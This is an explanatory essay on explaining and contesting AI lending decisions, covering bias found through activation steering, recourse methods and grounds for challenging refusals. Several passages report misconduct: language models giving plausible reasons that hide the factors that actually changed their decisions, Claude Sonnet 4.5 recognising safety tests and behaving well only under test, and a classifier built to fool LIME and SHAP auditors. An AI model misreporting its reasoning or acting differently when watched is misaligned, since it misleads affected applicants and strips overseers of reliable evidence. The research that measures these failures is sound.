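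Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, describe a case where inspecting a model's activations revealed a difference between groups of applicants that testing its decisions did not. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with the two applications in each pair differing only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.13 per cent of applications with Black names and 27.27 per cent of those with White names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. But the difference between the two groups' average activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a large value just before the last.

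They took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and added multiples of this difference to the model's activations, pushing them towards the Black average. In the most sensitive middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction for approved applications with Black-associated names changed few decisions. As a check, they repeated the experiment with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect.

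No real application would move the activations by 40 times the average difference between the groups, so the experiment does not show that the model refused anyone because of race. It does show that the model retains information about race that can affect a decision. An auditor has good reason to take that seriously, because Karvonen and Marks also found Gemma 3 12B to be fair under a simple prompt and biased under a realistic one. The internal result would justify testing the model under many more prompts before approving it. However, it would have been a poor predictor of the test results, since the bias in hiring favoured Black candidates.

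Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders on the same model and found no pattern that clearly represented race. They suggest that the information may be spread across many patterns, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. An auditor who relied on this tool alone would have missed something that steering revealed, so finding no sign of bias inside a model does not prove that the model is free of it.

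### When a readable explanation is false

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model did. Orgad and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on whether people can understand the explanation. If a lender wrongly tells the applicant that debt caused the refusal, the applicant may understand the explanation, pay off €2,500 and be refused again.

The lender can check a claim about debt by changing the debt figure and running the network again. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to test an explanation in terms of internal parts by changing the parts it names, then checking that the behaviour changes as predicted and that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

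Such checks matter because a deployer can fake a reassuring explanation, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of a case, many of which do not resemble any real person's record. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that first sorted records into real and altered. It then used a sensitive feature, such as race, to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide altered ones, so the explanations could give the harmless feature as the main reason. The trick worked better against LIME than SHAP.

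A lender could use the same trick to refuse everyone from a particular district while citing income and debt in its explanations. An expert who inspected the system would find the switch, and so would an auditor who submitted pairs of realistic applications that differed only in the address.

Language models can mislead people without anyone intending it, because they write plausible reasons on request. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard and one of Slack's co-authors, calls them "deceptively explainable" in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Lakkaraju says doctors found such reasons convincing, but that changing the facts given as the basis for a model's output did not change that output.

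Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for any mention of race or gender in the conditions where commercial models had shown bias, and found none. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and the written reasoning acknowledged neither factor for any of them.

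Arcuschin and colleagues found that, in one lending case, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but neither answer cited religion. When the model refused the loan, it called the applicant's ratio of debt to income a decisive problem. When it approved the loan, it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An applicant who read the refusal would reasonably conclude that debt was the reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people with minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

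Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' demographics far more often than the other six models, though sometimes only to call them irrelevant. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was correlated with bias in the answers, but mostly with correlation coefficients below 0.6. Reading the reasoning will therefore catch some biased decisions but miss many others.

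Sometimes a stated reason can be shown to be unfounded. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications. The models saw each application twice, once with details of the actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income. A model that refused a loan had to choose from the nine standard reasons that American lenders report.

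One model, adapted for finance, often chose credit history as its reason for refusing an application, although the prompt contained no information about anyone's credit. The model refused some applications from majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia both with the original neighbourhood and with a White one substituted. For these, it gave credit history as the reason 52.6 per cent of the time with the original neighbourhood and 45.9 per cent with the White one. The prompt is enough to show, without inspecting activations, that these applicants' credit records cannot have been the reason.

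Another model, Mistral 7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little wrong. But among refused applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave the reason "other" for 51.3 per cent of the originals and 7.7 per cent of the White versions. Unlike a claim about debt, "other" gives the applicant nothing to dispute. Asking the four models to be fair made this gap more common.

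The small models may have relied on the neighbourhood because the prompts left out facts that real underwriters use, such as credit scores. The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. A deployer that wants to pass on a model's stated reasons should still test them first, because their plausibility is not evidence that they are true.

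### What interpretability researchers mean by "actionable"

Some interpretability researchers have complained that their field produces too little of practical use. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. They ask how precisely a paper specifies an action and how good the evidence is that the action works. They also want researchers to compare their methods with simpler alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or training the model further, which have often proved better at controlling language models. Karvonen and Marks partly meet this standard. They compared their edit with four warnings against discrimination, but not with further training.

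Orgad and colleagues use "actionable" mostly with people other than the person affected in mind. Their table of audiences lists developers and researchers, deployment engineers, domain experts, end users, and policymakers and auditors. The end users are people who decide whether to trust or override an output, which a refused applicant cannot do. They acknowledge that an older line of research already uses "actionable" for explanations that help people get a different result, for example by raising their income to obtain a loan. Their own definition is broader and includes making models perform better, so a paper could fully meet it without giving the applicant anything to act on.

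In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains that it has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now recommends choosing a measurable *proxy task*, where success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal, and trying simple methods first.

The team draws this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team improved the autoencoders on technical measures without learning much about whether they were useful. When it finally tested them on practical tasks, several results were disappointing. For example, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

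Its example of success is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the direction representing this awareness from the model's internal activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases.

The final goal here is the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, also ties proxy tasks to safety goals in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change. The approach would also be well suited to ensuring fair treatment of loan applicants, though this is not among the stated aims. Arcuschin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model and found that their outside test detected 85 per cent of them. If internal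 methods had to pass a similar check by finding biases planted in lending models, courts and regulators would know how far to rely on those methods.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a proxy task proves little unless it rules out other internal explanations that would work equally well on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For instance, an edit that removes bias between two lists of names might rely on something peculiar to those names. The result with college affiliations eases this concern, because the same direction worked when the clue to race was a college affiliation instead of a name.

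### From an internal finding to the affected person

An internal finding can help a particular applicant only if somebody can inspect the model. Most methods need the model's weights, which the companies behind the leading commercial models keep secret. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but they could edit only open models. An employer that rents a closed model can likewise test it for bias but can't edit it. Orgad and colleagues say that even when the weights are open, people outside the field often lack the expertise to use the tools.

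The finding then has to connect to real decisions. An applicant who shows a court that steering can turn approvals into refusals has shown only what the model could do under artificial conditions. To prove how it handled their own application, they would need their file, the version of the model that processed it and the exact prompt, so that an expert could change the suspect factor and run the case again.

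If the fault is real, the deployer has to fix it. Shen and colleagues say techniques exist for correcting a model without retraining it from scratch, but they need more work, especially for systems with many interacting parts. They also ask what a deployer should log in case a group it has not been monitoring later complains, since every extra record is a privacy risk for the people in it.

The person affected is most likely to miss out after the repair, because fixing a model does not reopen its past decisions. Editing the hiring models would change how they treat the next candidate, but someone they rejected last month would hear nothing unless the employer reran the old applications and contacted the people whose results changed. Similarly, the lender could remove h2 today and approve the next person who earns €30,000 and owes €20,000, but the first applicant's refusal would stand, and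 that applicant would not know that the lender had removed the rule behind it.

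## Recourse: telling people what they could change

An applicant whose refusal stands can apply again, and would first want to know what to change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, precisely defined recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing inputs they can control. Much of the later research is about models that do not stay fixed and changes that people turn out to be unable to make.

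### Searching for the nearest approval

Most recourse methods build on a search that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, devised for finding counterfactual explanations. Training a network means keeping the cases fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse: they keep the weights fixed and adjust the case. They look for the altered record x′ that solves

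min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual record, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record x′, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is a penalty for missing that output, weighted by λ, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. In practice, a computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

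For the refused loan, the target is a score of 0, and d is the squared straight-line distance in the network's units of €10,000. With λ = 1, the best record has an income of €30,833 and debt of €18,333. Its score is about −0.08, so the lender would still refuse. With λ = 10, the score rises to −0.01. As λ grows further, the best record approaches an income of €31,000 and debt of €18,000, and finding this point doesn't require interpreting h1 or h2.

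Other ways of measuring distance lead to other advice:

| How the lender measures distance | Nearest approval | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Income €31,000, debt €18,000 | €1,000 more income, €2,000 less debt |
| Sum of the changes in euros | Income €30,000, debt €17,500 | €2,500 less debt |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread | Income €35,000, debt €20,000 | €5,000 more income |

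The last row assumes that incomes typically differ from the median by €12,000 and debts by €4,000. Earning €5,000 more then counts as a change of 5/12, or 0.42, and owing €2,500 less counts as a change of 2.5/4, or 0.63. The network and the applicant are the same in every row, so the lender's choice of measure determines the advice, even if the lender doesn't realise it.

Wachter and colleagues suggest the measure in the last row as a first choice, partly because it tends to change only a few features, so the result is easier to explain. They tested several measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the nearest record with an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual American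 scale of 0 to 4. With their preferred measure, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

### Limiting the search to what a person can change

For both Black students in that example, the nearest record also changed their race to white. This might help them challenge the prediction, but it is useless as advice. Ustun and colleagues therefore restrict the search to a set of feasible actions, A(x):

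min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

An action a is a list of changes to the person's features, and +1 stands for approval. Some features cannot change. Others can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and some can change only in whole steps, such as the number of credit cards a person holds. Among the remaining actions that lead to approval, the method finds the one that takes the person the least effort.

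Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles, which shows how unusual a change would be among the people the model assesses. In one version, the cost of an action is the largest percentile shift it requires in any feature. Suppose €1,000 of income corresponds to three percentile points around this applicant's level, and €1,000 of debt corresponds to four. Earning €35,000 would then have a cost of 15 points, and cutting debt to €17,500 would have a cost of 10. The lowest-cost action combines the two, since an income of €32,000 and debt of €18,500 require a shift of only 6 points in each.

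The restrictions can also leave a person with no option. If the applicant's debt is a loan that they cannot repay early, only a higher income will help. If they also cannot earn more than €34,000, they have no recourse from this lender. The software of Ustun and colleagues can prove that no feasible action exists, usually in under a tenth of a second, but only for linear models, which add up weighted features without hidden units. For other models they suggest a linear approximation around the person's record. This may find an action that works, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

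A proof of this kind is valuable because developers can remove recourse without noticing. Ustun and colleagues trained linear models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, increasing the penalty for using many features each time, which had little effect on accuracy. Everyone had recourse under the models with small penalties, but some people had none under those with larger penalties, and the median change the others needed to make rose from 20 percentile points to 39. Some people had no recourse because the models used a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A lender could instead record whether the person had defaulted recently.

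A list of several options, which Ustun and colleagues call a *flipset*, is more useful than the single option ranked easiest, because the applicant may know that option is impossible. The options have to be actionable for that particular person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) points out that rules about what people in general can change do not guarantee that someone in unusual circumstances can follow the advice.

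### When one change causes another

Suppose the applicant decides to aim for €35,000 and takes a course that leads to a better job. The course costs €3,000, which they borrow. They now earn €35,000 but owe €23,000:

z = max(0, 3.5 − 2.3) − max(0, 2.3 − 1) − 0.5 = 1.2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = −0.6

The lender refuses again, and the score is lower than before the course. With that debt, the applicant would need an income of €41,000. The original advice was true of the network, since an income of €35,000 with a debt of €20,000 does lead to approval, but the applicant could not reach that income without increasing the debt.

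In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proved that, in general, advice taken directly from a counterfactual is sure to work only if the features a person changes have no effect on the others. Their alternative, *causal recourse*, searches for the easiest action after accounting for its effects on other features. It requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on other features and on the person's particular circumstances.

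The side effects can also help. In their example, a bank approves a loan when a person's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which makes $200,000. A counterfactual search would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a raise in three steps:

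1. They work out what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
2. They set the salary to a new value, here $85,000.
3. They recalculate everything that depends on it. Savings become 30 per cent of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Karimi and colleagues tested the method on 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as risky. Following advice from ordinary counterfactuals took more effort than following the method's advice, by an average of 39 per cent when the model was a logistic regression and 65 per cent when it was a decision tree. However, they estimated the causal equations from the same data and assumed the equations were correct, so these figures show how much effort a person would save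 if the lender had that causal knowledge.

Getting the equations wrong can lead to bad advice. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need another 0.5 of income. But if they spend half of whatever extra they earn, they need another 1, and if they spend all of it, no raise will be enough.

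Few lenders have reliable causal models of their customers' circumstances. Wachter and colleagues left such models out, arguing that they are difficult to build and explain, and unnecessary for helping someone check their data for mistakes. This is a good reason to omit them when explaining a past decision, but a weaker one when somebody may spend €3,000 because of the advice. A lender without a causal model could at least ask the applicant how they intend to raise their income, and then enter the expected debt along with the higher income.

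### Being approved and being able to repay

The applicant could also borrow €2,500 from a cousin, pay off part of the recorded debt and apply again. The lender's file would show a debt of €17,500 and the network would approve the loan. But the applicant would still owe €20,000 in total and would be no more likely to repay.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the model's prediction, from *improvement*, a change in the real outcome the model is meant to predict. Its example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid using their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is just as infectious. Causal recourse does not prevent this, because it considers how features affect one another but not how they affect the real outcome.

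König and colleagues therefore recommend the cheapest action a for which the probability of improvement is high enough:

min cost(a), subject to P(Y = 1 after doing a, given the person's record) ≥ γ

For a loan, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. They also proved that, with a suitable predictor, someone who follows the advice will be accepted with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the model's threshold. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this minimum is 0.9.

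They compared the methods on simulated people, because nobody can observe how a real person would have turned out had they acted differently. One simulation predicted programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. With counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, everyone got advice to improve their GitHub profile, for example by posting more often. Following this advice changed the prediction but left almost everyone as unskilled as before. With the new method, the advice was to get a degree or work experience, which made people more skilled and got them accepted but required much more effort.

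König and colleagues think that both lenders and applicants should prefer improvement-focused advice. A lender that promises to honour advice that doesn't improve anything has made "a binding commitment to misclassification", and one that makes no promise may waste the applicant's effort. The applicant also has reason to avoid a loan they cannot repay. But they may need the loan now, and improvement-focused advice leaves out easier routes to approval. König and colleagues acknowledge that gaming a model can be justified if its task is morally questionable. Gaming a questionable rule might be justified too. If the lender has no good reason to count debt above €10,000 twice, an applicant who finds a way around h2 has only avoided an unjustified penalty.

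### Advice that goes out of date

An applicant who does only what the least demanding advice requires ends up exactly on the threshold. Suppose the applicant pays off the €2,500 over a year, and the lender meanwhile retrains its network on newer data. Retraining changes only the constant in the output unit, from −0.5 to −0.7. The applicant's score is now 1.25 − 0.75 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the lender refuses again. Debt would now have to fall to €16,500.

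This can happen even when the old model was good. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) compares models trained on earlier and later data. In a bail dataset, the two models were similarly accurate on both sets of data, but the later one rejected a significant number of people the earlier one would have accepted.

The applicant's own circumstances can change too. Plečko and colleagues compare a second application to retaking an exam. A student who has gone to extra classes may also have slept badly or be under more stress than the first time. The researchers therefore estimate the probability that a second attempt will succeed, instead of assuming that only one thing has changed since the first.

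A partial remedy is to recommend slightly more than the minimum change. If the applicant cuts debt to €16,000, the score under the original network is 0.3, so the approval would survive either the change in the constant or a pay cut of €3,000, but not both. This protects applicants, but it makes all of them do more, including those for whom the minimum would have been enough. The lender could instead put an expiry date on its advice and honour it until then, even if it has changed the model. The lender would then bear the risk of its own retraining during that period.

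Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model has learned that good programmers are active on GitHub. If the employer advises rejected candidates to be more active, many of them will use tools that post automatically. Once the model is retrained on their records, activity will no longer indicate skill and will no longer raise a candidate's score. Advice to earn a master's degree should keep working, because people learn something by earning one.

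König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that this danger arises when advice involves features that are effects of the quality being predicted, as GitHub activity is an effect of skill. They recommend advising people to change only the causes of that quality. In their experiments, improvement-focused advice stayed valid in a wide range of settings, while standard counterfactuals and causal recourse often failed. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) designs the model and the advice together, so that the employer would anticipate how candidates will respond. Both solutions depend on knowing which features are causes, and lenders and employers usually don't know this.

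### When many people follow the advice

Even good advice about real causes can fail if the number of loans is limited. Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans and gives them to the 100 applicants with the highest scores, all of them above 0. It tells 60 refused applicants how to reach a score of exactly 0, and all 60 do so. The lender still has money for only 100 loans, and the original 100 applicants still have higher scores, so none of the 60 gets a loan despite their effort.

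Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies this problem with a scoring model that never changes. Only the threshold moves, because the decision-maker always accepts the same share of people. Jabbari's method decides which rejected people should receive advice and what score each should aim for, so as to minimise

C − λV

C is the average cost of the changes, V is the share of initially rejected people who are accepted after the threshold moves, and λ is the weight on acceptance. The algorithm proposes a set of targets, calculates how people would respond and where the threshold would end up, then adjusts the targets.

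Jabbari tested it on four real datasets, including two about credit, and two artificial ones. Advising everyone who could reach the original threshold to do so took them effort but hardly increased the share accepted compared with giving no advice. Higher targets worked better. Setting the same target for everyone often took the least effort to achieve low or moderate acceptance rates, while personal targets achieved the highest rates but required more effort. In one test on Californian income data, 51.4 per cent of the people initially rejected were accepted when given personal targets, with an average effort of 1.11. A common target achieved about the same rate with an average effort of 0.61.

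The simulated people usually did everything the method recommended. When only half of them did so in a test on German credit data, total effort fell by half. The share accepted fell less, from 31.2 to 20.9 per cent, because those who made the effort faced less competition.

However, when the number of places is fixed, advice cannot increase the number of people accepted. Every applicant who succeeds displaces someone else, and Jabbari notes that the method does not count what those people lose. A lender in this position should therefore not promise that a particular change will lead to approval. It could give a higher target and an honest estimate of the chances, or advise fewer people. Advising fewer people would spare some of them wasted effort, but the lender would have to decide who is not told how to improve.

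### Unequal effort

In Jabbari's test on the Adult dataset, the method with personal targets produced advice for about 84 per cent of the eligible men and 67 per cent of the eligible women. Among people initially rejected, the share accepted rose by about 23 percentage points for men and 11 for women. Nothing in the method required it to treat the groups equally.

Even when everyone receives advice, some groups may also have to change more than others to be approved. Ustun and colleagues trained two models to predict financial distress, one on people of all ages and one without anybody under 35, to imitate the shortage of young people in credit records. Each model approved 10 per cent of applicants. Young adults refused by the first model needed a median change of 14 percentile points to be approved, compared with 66 under the second model, which for most people would mean a drastic change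 in their finances. The difference was smaller in other age groups.

In another dataset, the difficulty of recourse differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though the model did not use gender. A lender that compares only approval rates would miss such differences, so Ustun and colleagues propose measuring the difficulty of recourse for each group before using a model. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) also calculates what each individual would have to do to reach a given outcome, but uses the causal version of recourse.

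These comparisons are only as fair as their measure of how hard each change is. A young office worker may be able to move up ten percentile points in income with one promotion, while the same rise may be out of reach for someone who looks after a parent full time. Ustun and colleagues treat the two changes as equally hard by default, though they allow experts to adjust the measure.

### Why recourse matters

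Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is valuable because it helps people make long-term plans. Alfano (2023), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, explains that these plans depend on decisions others will make years later. There is little point in saving for a deposit on a house if banks may refuse a mortgage for reasons nobody can discover. A person who knows that every refusal will come with a way to reverse it can start plans that would otherwise be too risky, so the guarantee is valuable even to people who are never refused.

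Alfano's main example is Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme that Vredenburgh also discusses, which falsely accused nearly half a million people of welfare fraud. Those people needed the government to withdraw the accusation, not advice on how to qualify next time. The example fits because the definition of recourse here is broad enough to include correcting a false record. The argument about planning supports both advice and correction, while Robodebt itself is a reason to let people challenge decisions.

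Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, whose view Huang and Grote summarise, start from the capability approach, an ethical theory that assesses people's lives by their real options to do and be what they value. On this view, a recommendation is valuable only if it adds a real option. The lender should therefore offer the applicant several different routes and consider the time and money each would take. Someone who cannot work more hours gains nothing from learning that €35,000 would be enough. A technical method that recommends only the easiest change will rarely meet this standard.

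### Who has to change

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object to treating recourse as the ethical ideal for explaining AI decisions. They argue that advice about what to change can hide the reasons for a decision. They do not reject recourse altogether, and Sullivan also co-authored the capability argument.

Their main case is a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Age had the most weight in the decision, but the applicant cannot change it, so a recourse method will recommend the changes to debt and income. Leaving out impossible changes makes the advice usable, but it also hides the role of age, the one fact that might lead the applicant to consult a lawyer.

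Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the landlord broke safety regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could act on this explanation in their next flat, but it would still be absurd, because the landlord was the one who should have acted differently.

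The bank may also choose whichever true statements suit it. A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call a motivated search through them *explanation hacking*. They compare it to *p-hacking*, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a publishable result. If the lender in the running example preferred not to draw attention to its penalty on debt, it could adopt a measure that makes reducing debt look difficult. Its letters would then nearly always recommend earning more, without the lender having to search case by case.

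They propose that developers register the assumptions and values in their method in advance, so that auditors can check them, and keep to the method even when the result is unwelcome. This would stop a lender from picking a convenient explanation for each applicant, but the lender could still register a convenient measure, so an auditor would need to examine the measure too.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also want every decision to come with an explanation of its central reasons, with any recourse advice labelled as a recommendation. This makes sense for the 65-year-old, who could then dispute the bank's age policy or go to a bank with a different one. It is harder to do in general, and they admit they have no method for separating central reasons from minor ones. Even for the refused loan in the running example, the main reason depends on which approved customer the lender uses for comparison.

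A lender can still reasonably tell the applicant that a debt of €17,500 would have been enough. People who need money often care more about getting it than about why they were refused, and withholding the figure on principle would not help them. But the advice depends on accurate records. If the lender has recorded a debt of €20,000 for someone who owes €15,000, it will tell them to pay off €2,500 that they do not owe.

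## Contestation: finding out whether the decision was wrong

Suppose the refused applicant had already repaid €8,000 of the €20,000 debt recorded in the lender's file. They therefore owe €12,000, well under the €17,500 at which the lender would have approved the loan. To get the refusal reversed, they need evidence that it was wrong.

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving decision subjects information that can support a demand to revoke a decision. Contestation concerns one past decision, whereas recourse concerns the next one and justification concerns the model's use on everybody. Contestation is also adversarial, because a loan applicant who contests a refusal suspects a mistake that the lender may not want found. An applicant who wants recourse, by contrast, trusts the lender's advice. To contest a refusal, the applicant has to find the error in their own case, while the lender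 has to show that its model is reliable in general.

Huang and Grote require this information only to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. They call this the *triggering standard* and contrast it with an *overturn standard*, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Whether explanations help people challenge decisions depends heavily on which standard applies.

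### What makes a decision wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence would meet the higher standard. They judge a lender by its own principles and distinguish two ways it can fall short of them.

Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The *normatively correct* decision is

d* = y

so the lender approves exactly those people who would repay. "Normative" refers here to the aim the lender has committed itself to, whether or not that aim is morally good.

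Nobody can observe y in advance, so the lender has to judge by features. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x repays, and τ the lender's threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision is the one the features support:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A lender that sets a threshold accepts some mistakes. If 75 per cent of people with an income of €30,000 and debt of €12,000 repay, then with a threshold of 0.5, approving them all is epistemically correct, but approving the quarter who will default is still normatively incorrect.

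The lender doesn't know p either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the features in its records, x̃, so its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A refusal can therefore differ from the epistemically correct decision because the model is wrong or because the record is. Freiesleben and colleagues rank the possible errors in four levels, with the strongest ground for a challenge at the top:

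| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts the model never saw |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true features support approval | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
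| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

If the record is accurate, an epistemically incorrect decision about the applicant is also an error "somewhere", because the applicant belongs to their own neighbourhood. A wrong decision somewhere implies a wrong probability somewhere. The reverse does not hold, and most models make errors somewhere. A decision can also be normatively wrong without being epistemically wrong. For example, a refused applicant who later wins the lottery would have repaid the loan, but no evidence at the time supported lending to them.

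Freiesleben and colleagues think this approach suits disputes settled by negotiation, as most are, because the applicant only has to hold the lender to its own standards. It works best when the lender wants to know about its mistakes. A lender loses business by refusing good customers, but investigating a complaint may cost more than one loan would earn. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides' interests often conflict.

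### Why explanations mostly reveal errors nearby

An explanation derived from a model describes what the model does. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that such an explanation can show people where the model separates approvals from refusals, but can't show them where the model is mistaken unless they also apply their own intuitions.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, say that people usually rely on intuition to judge a model from a description of it. In their best example, a model that predicted complications from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors could see that this was wrong. Asthma patients had done better in the training data because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and received more intensive care.

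Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar oddity in lending. They trained a decision tree on German credit records, and it refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely.

But a correct intuition of this kind does not prove that the refusal was wrong. Their first theorem concerns *continuity*, the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose the correct decision is the same for an applicant and a close counterfactual. If the model refuses the applicant and approves the counterfactual, it must be wrong about at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't identify which.

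In their counterexample, people have a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The model estimates it as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, and the threshold is 0.5. The second row below uses 0.26 instead of the original 0.25, because at 0.25 the estimate would only equal the threshold and the model would refuse.

| Person | x | True probability | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
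|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 0.20 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Close counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.26 | Refuse | 0.52 | Approve |

The applicant is right that the model treats two similar people inconsistently, but the mistake was approving the other person, so correcting it would not get the applicant a loan.

The intuition that similar people should get similar decisions is also often wrong. Any lender with a cut-off will refuse someone almost identical to a person it approves, even if its probability estimates are perfect. Freiesleben and colleagues mention applicants aged 17 and 18, whom a lender has good legal reason to treat differently.

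LIME supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose a higher x makes repayment more likely, but LIME's formula shows the model's estimate falling as x rises. If the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong. This happens in the artificial example around x = 0.6, where the model's estimate is 0.8 and falls as x rises. Yet the model approves everyone within 0.1 of that point, and all these approvals are correct.

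*Anchors*, a method by the inventors of LIME, finds conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision about similar cases. For the lender's network, one such rule is "income below €32,000 and debt above €19,000", which always leads to a refusal. An applicant might object that anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least €10,000 should get a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues say that this kind of conflict, too, reveals only errors in nearby cases, but their counterexample involves a person to whom the intuitive rule does not apply. If the applicant's rule is correct and covers their own case, the refusal is wrong. The rule and the refusal letter are enough to show this without the Anchor, although the applicant still has to prove the rule, which is the hard part.

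Selbst and Barocas themselves call reliance on intuition unsatisfying. They discuss a case in which Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit in a footnote that while writing they disagreed about which animal had been pictured in snow, so the opposite explanation would have sounded just as convincing.

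People can often spot an absurd pattern by intuition, but intuition is less useful for judging patterns that are merely strange. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would not have known what to make of it. Finding patterns that nobody expected is one of the main reasons to use machine learning. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the constraints they faced and the alternatives they rejected. The applicant may find it unfair that the lender counts debt above €10,000 twice, but perhaps borrowers with large debts do default that much more often. Records of how the lender chose and tested its rule would help settle this.

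An explanation and a sound intuition together can therefore be enough to trigger a review, but they are rarely enough to overturn a decision. The German credit model deserved a review because it was right in about 68 per cent of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.

### Wrong data

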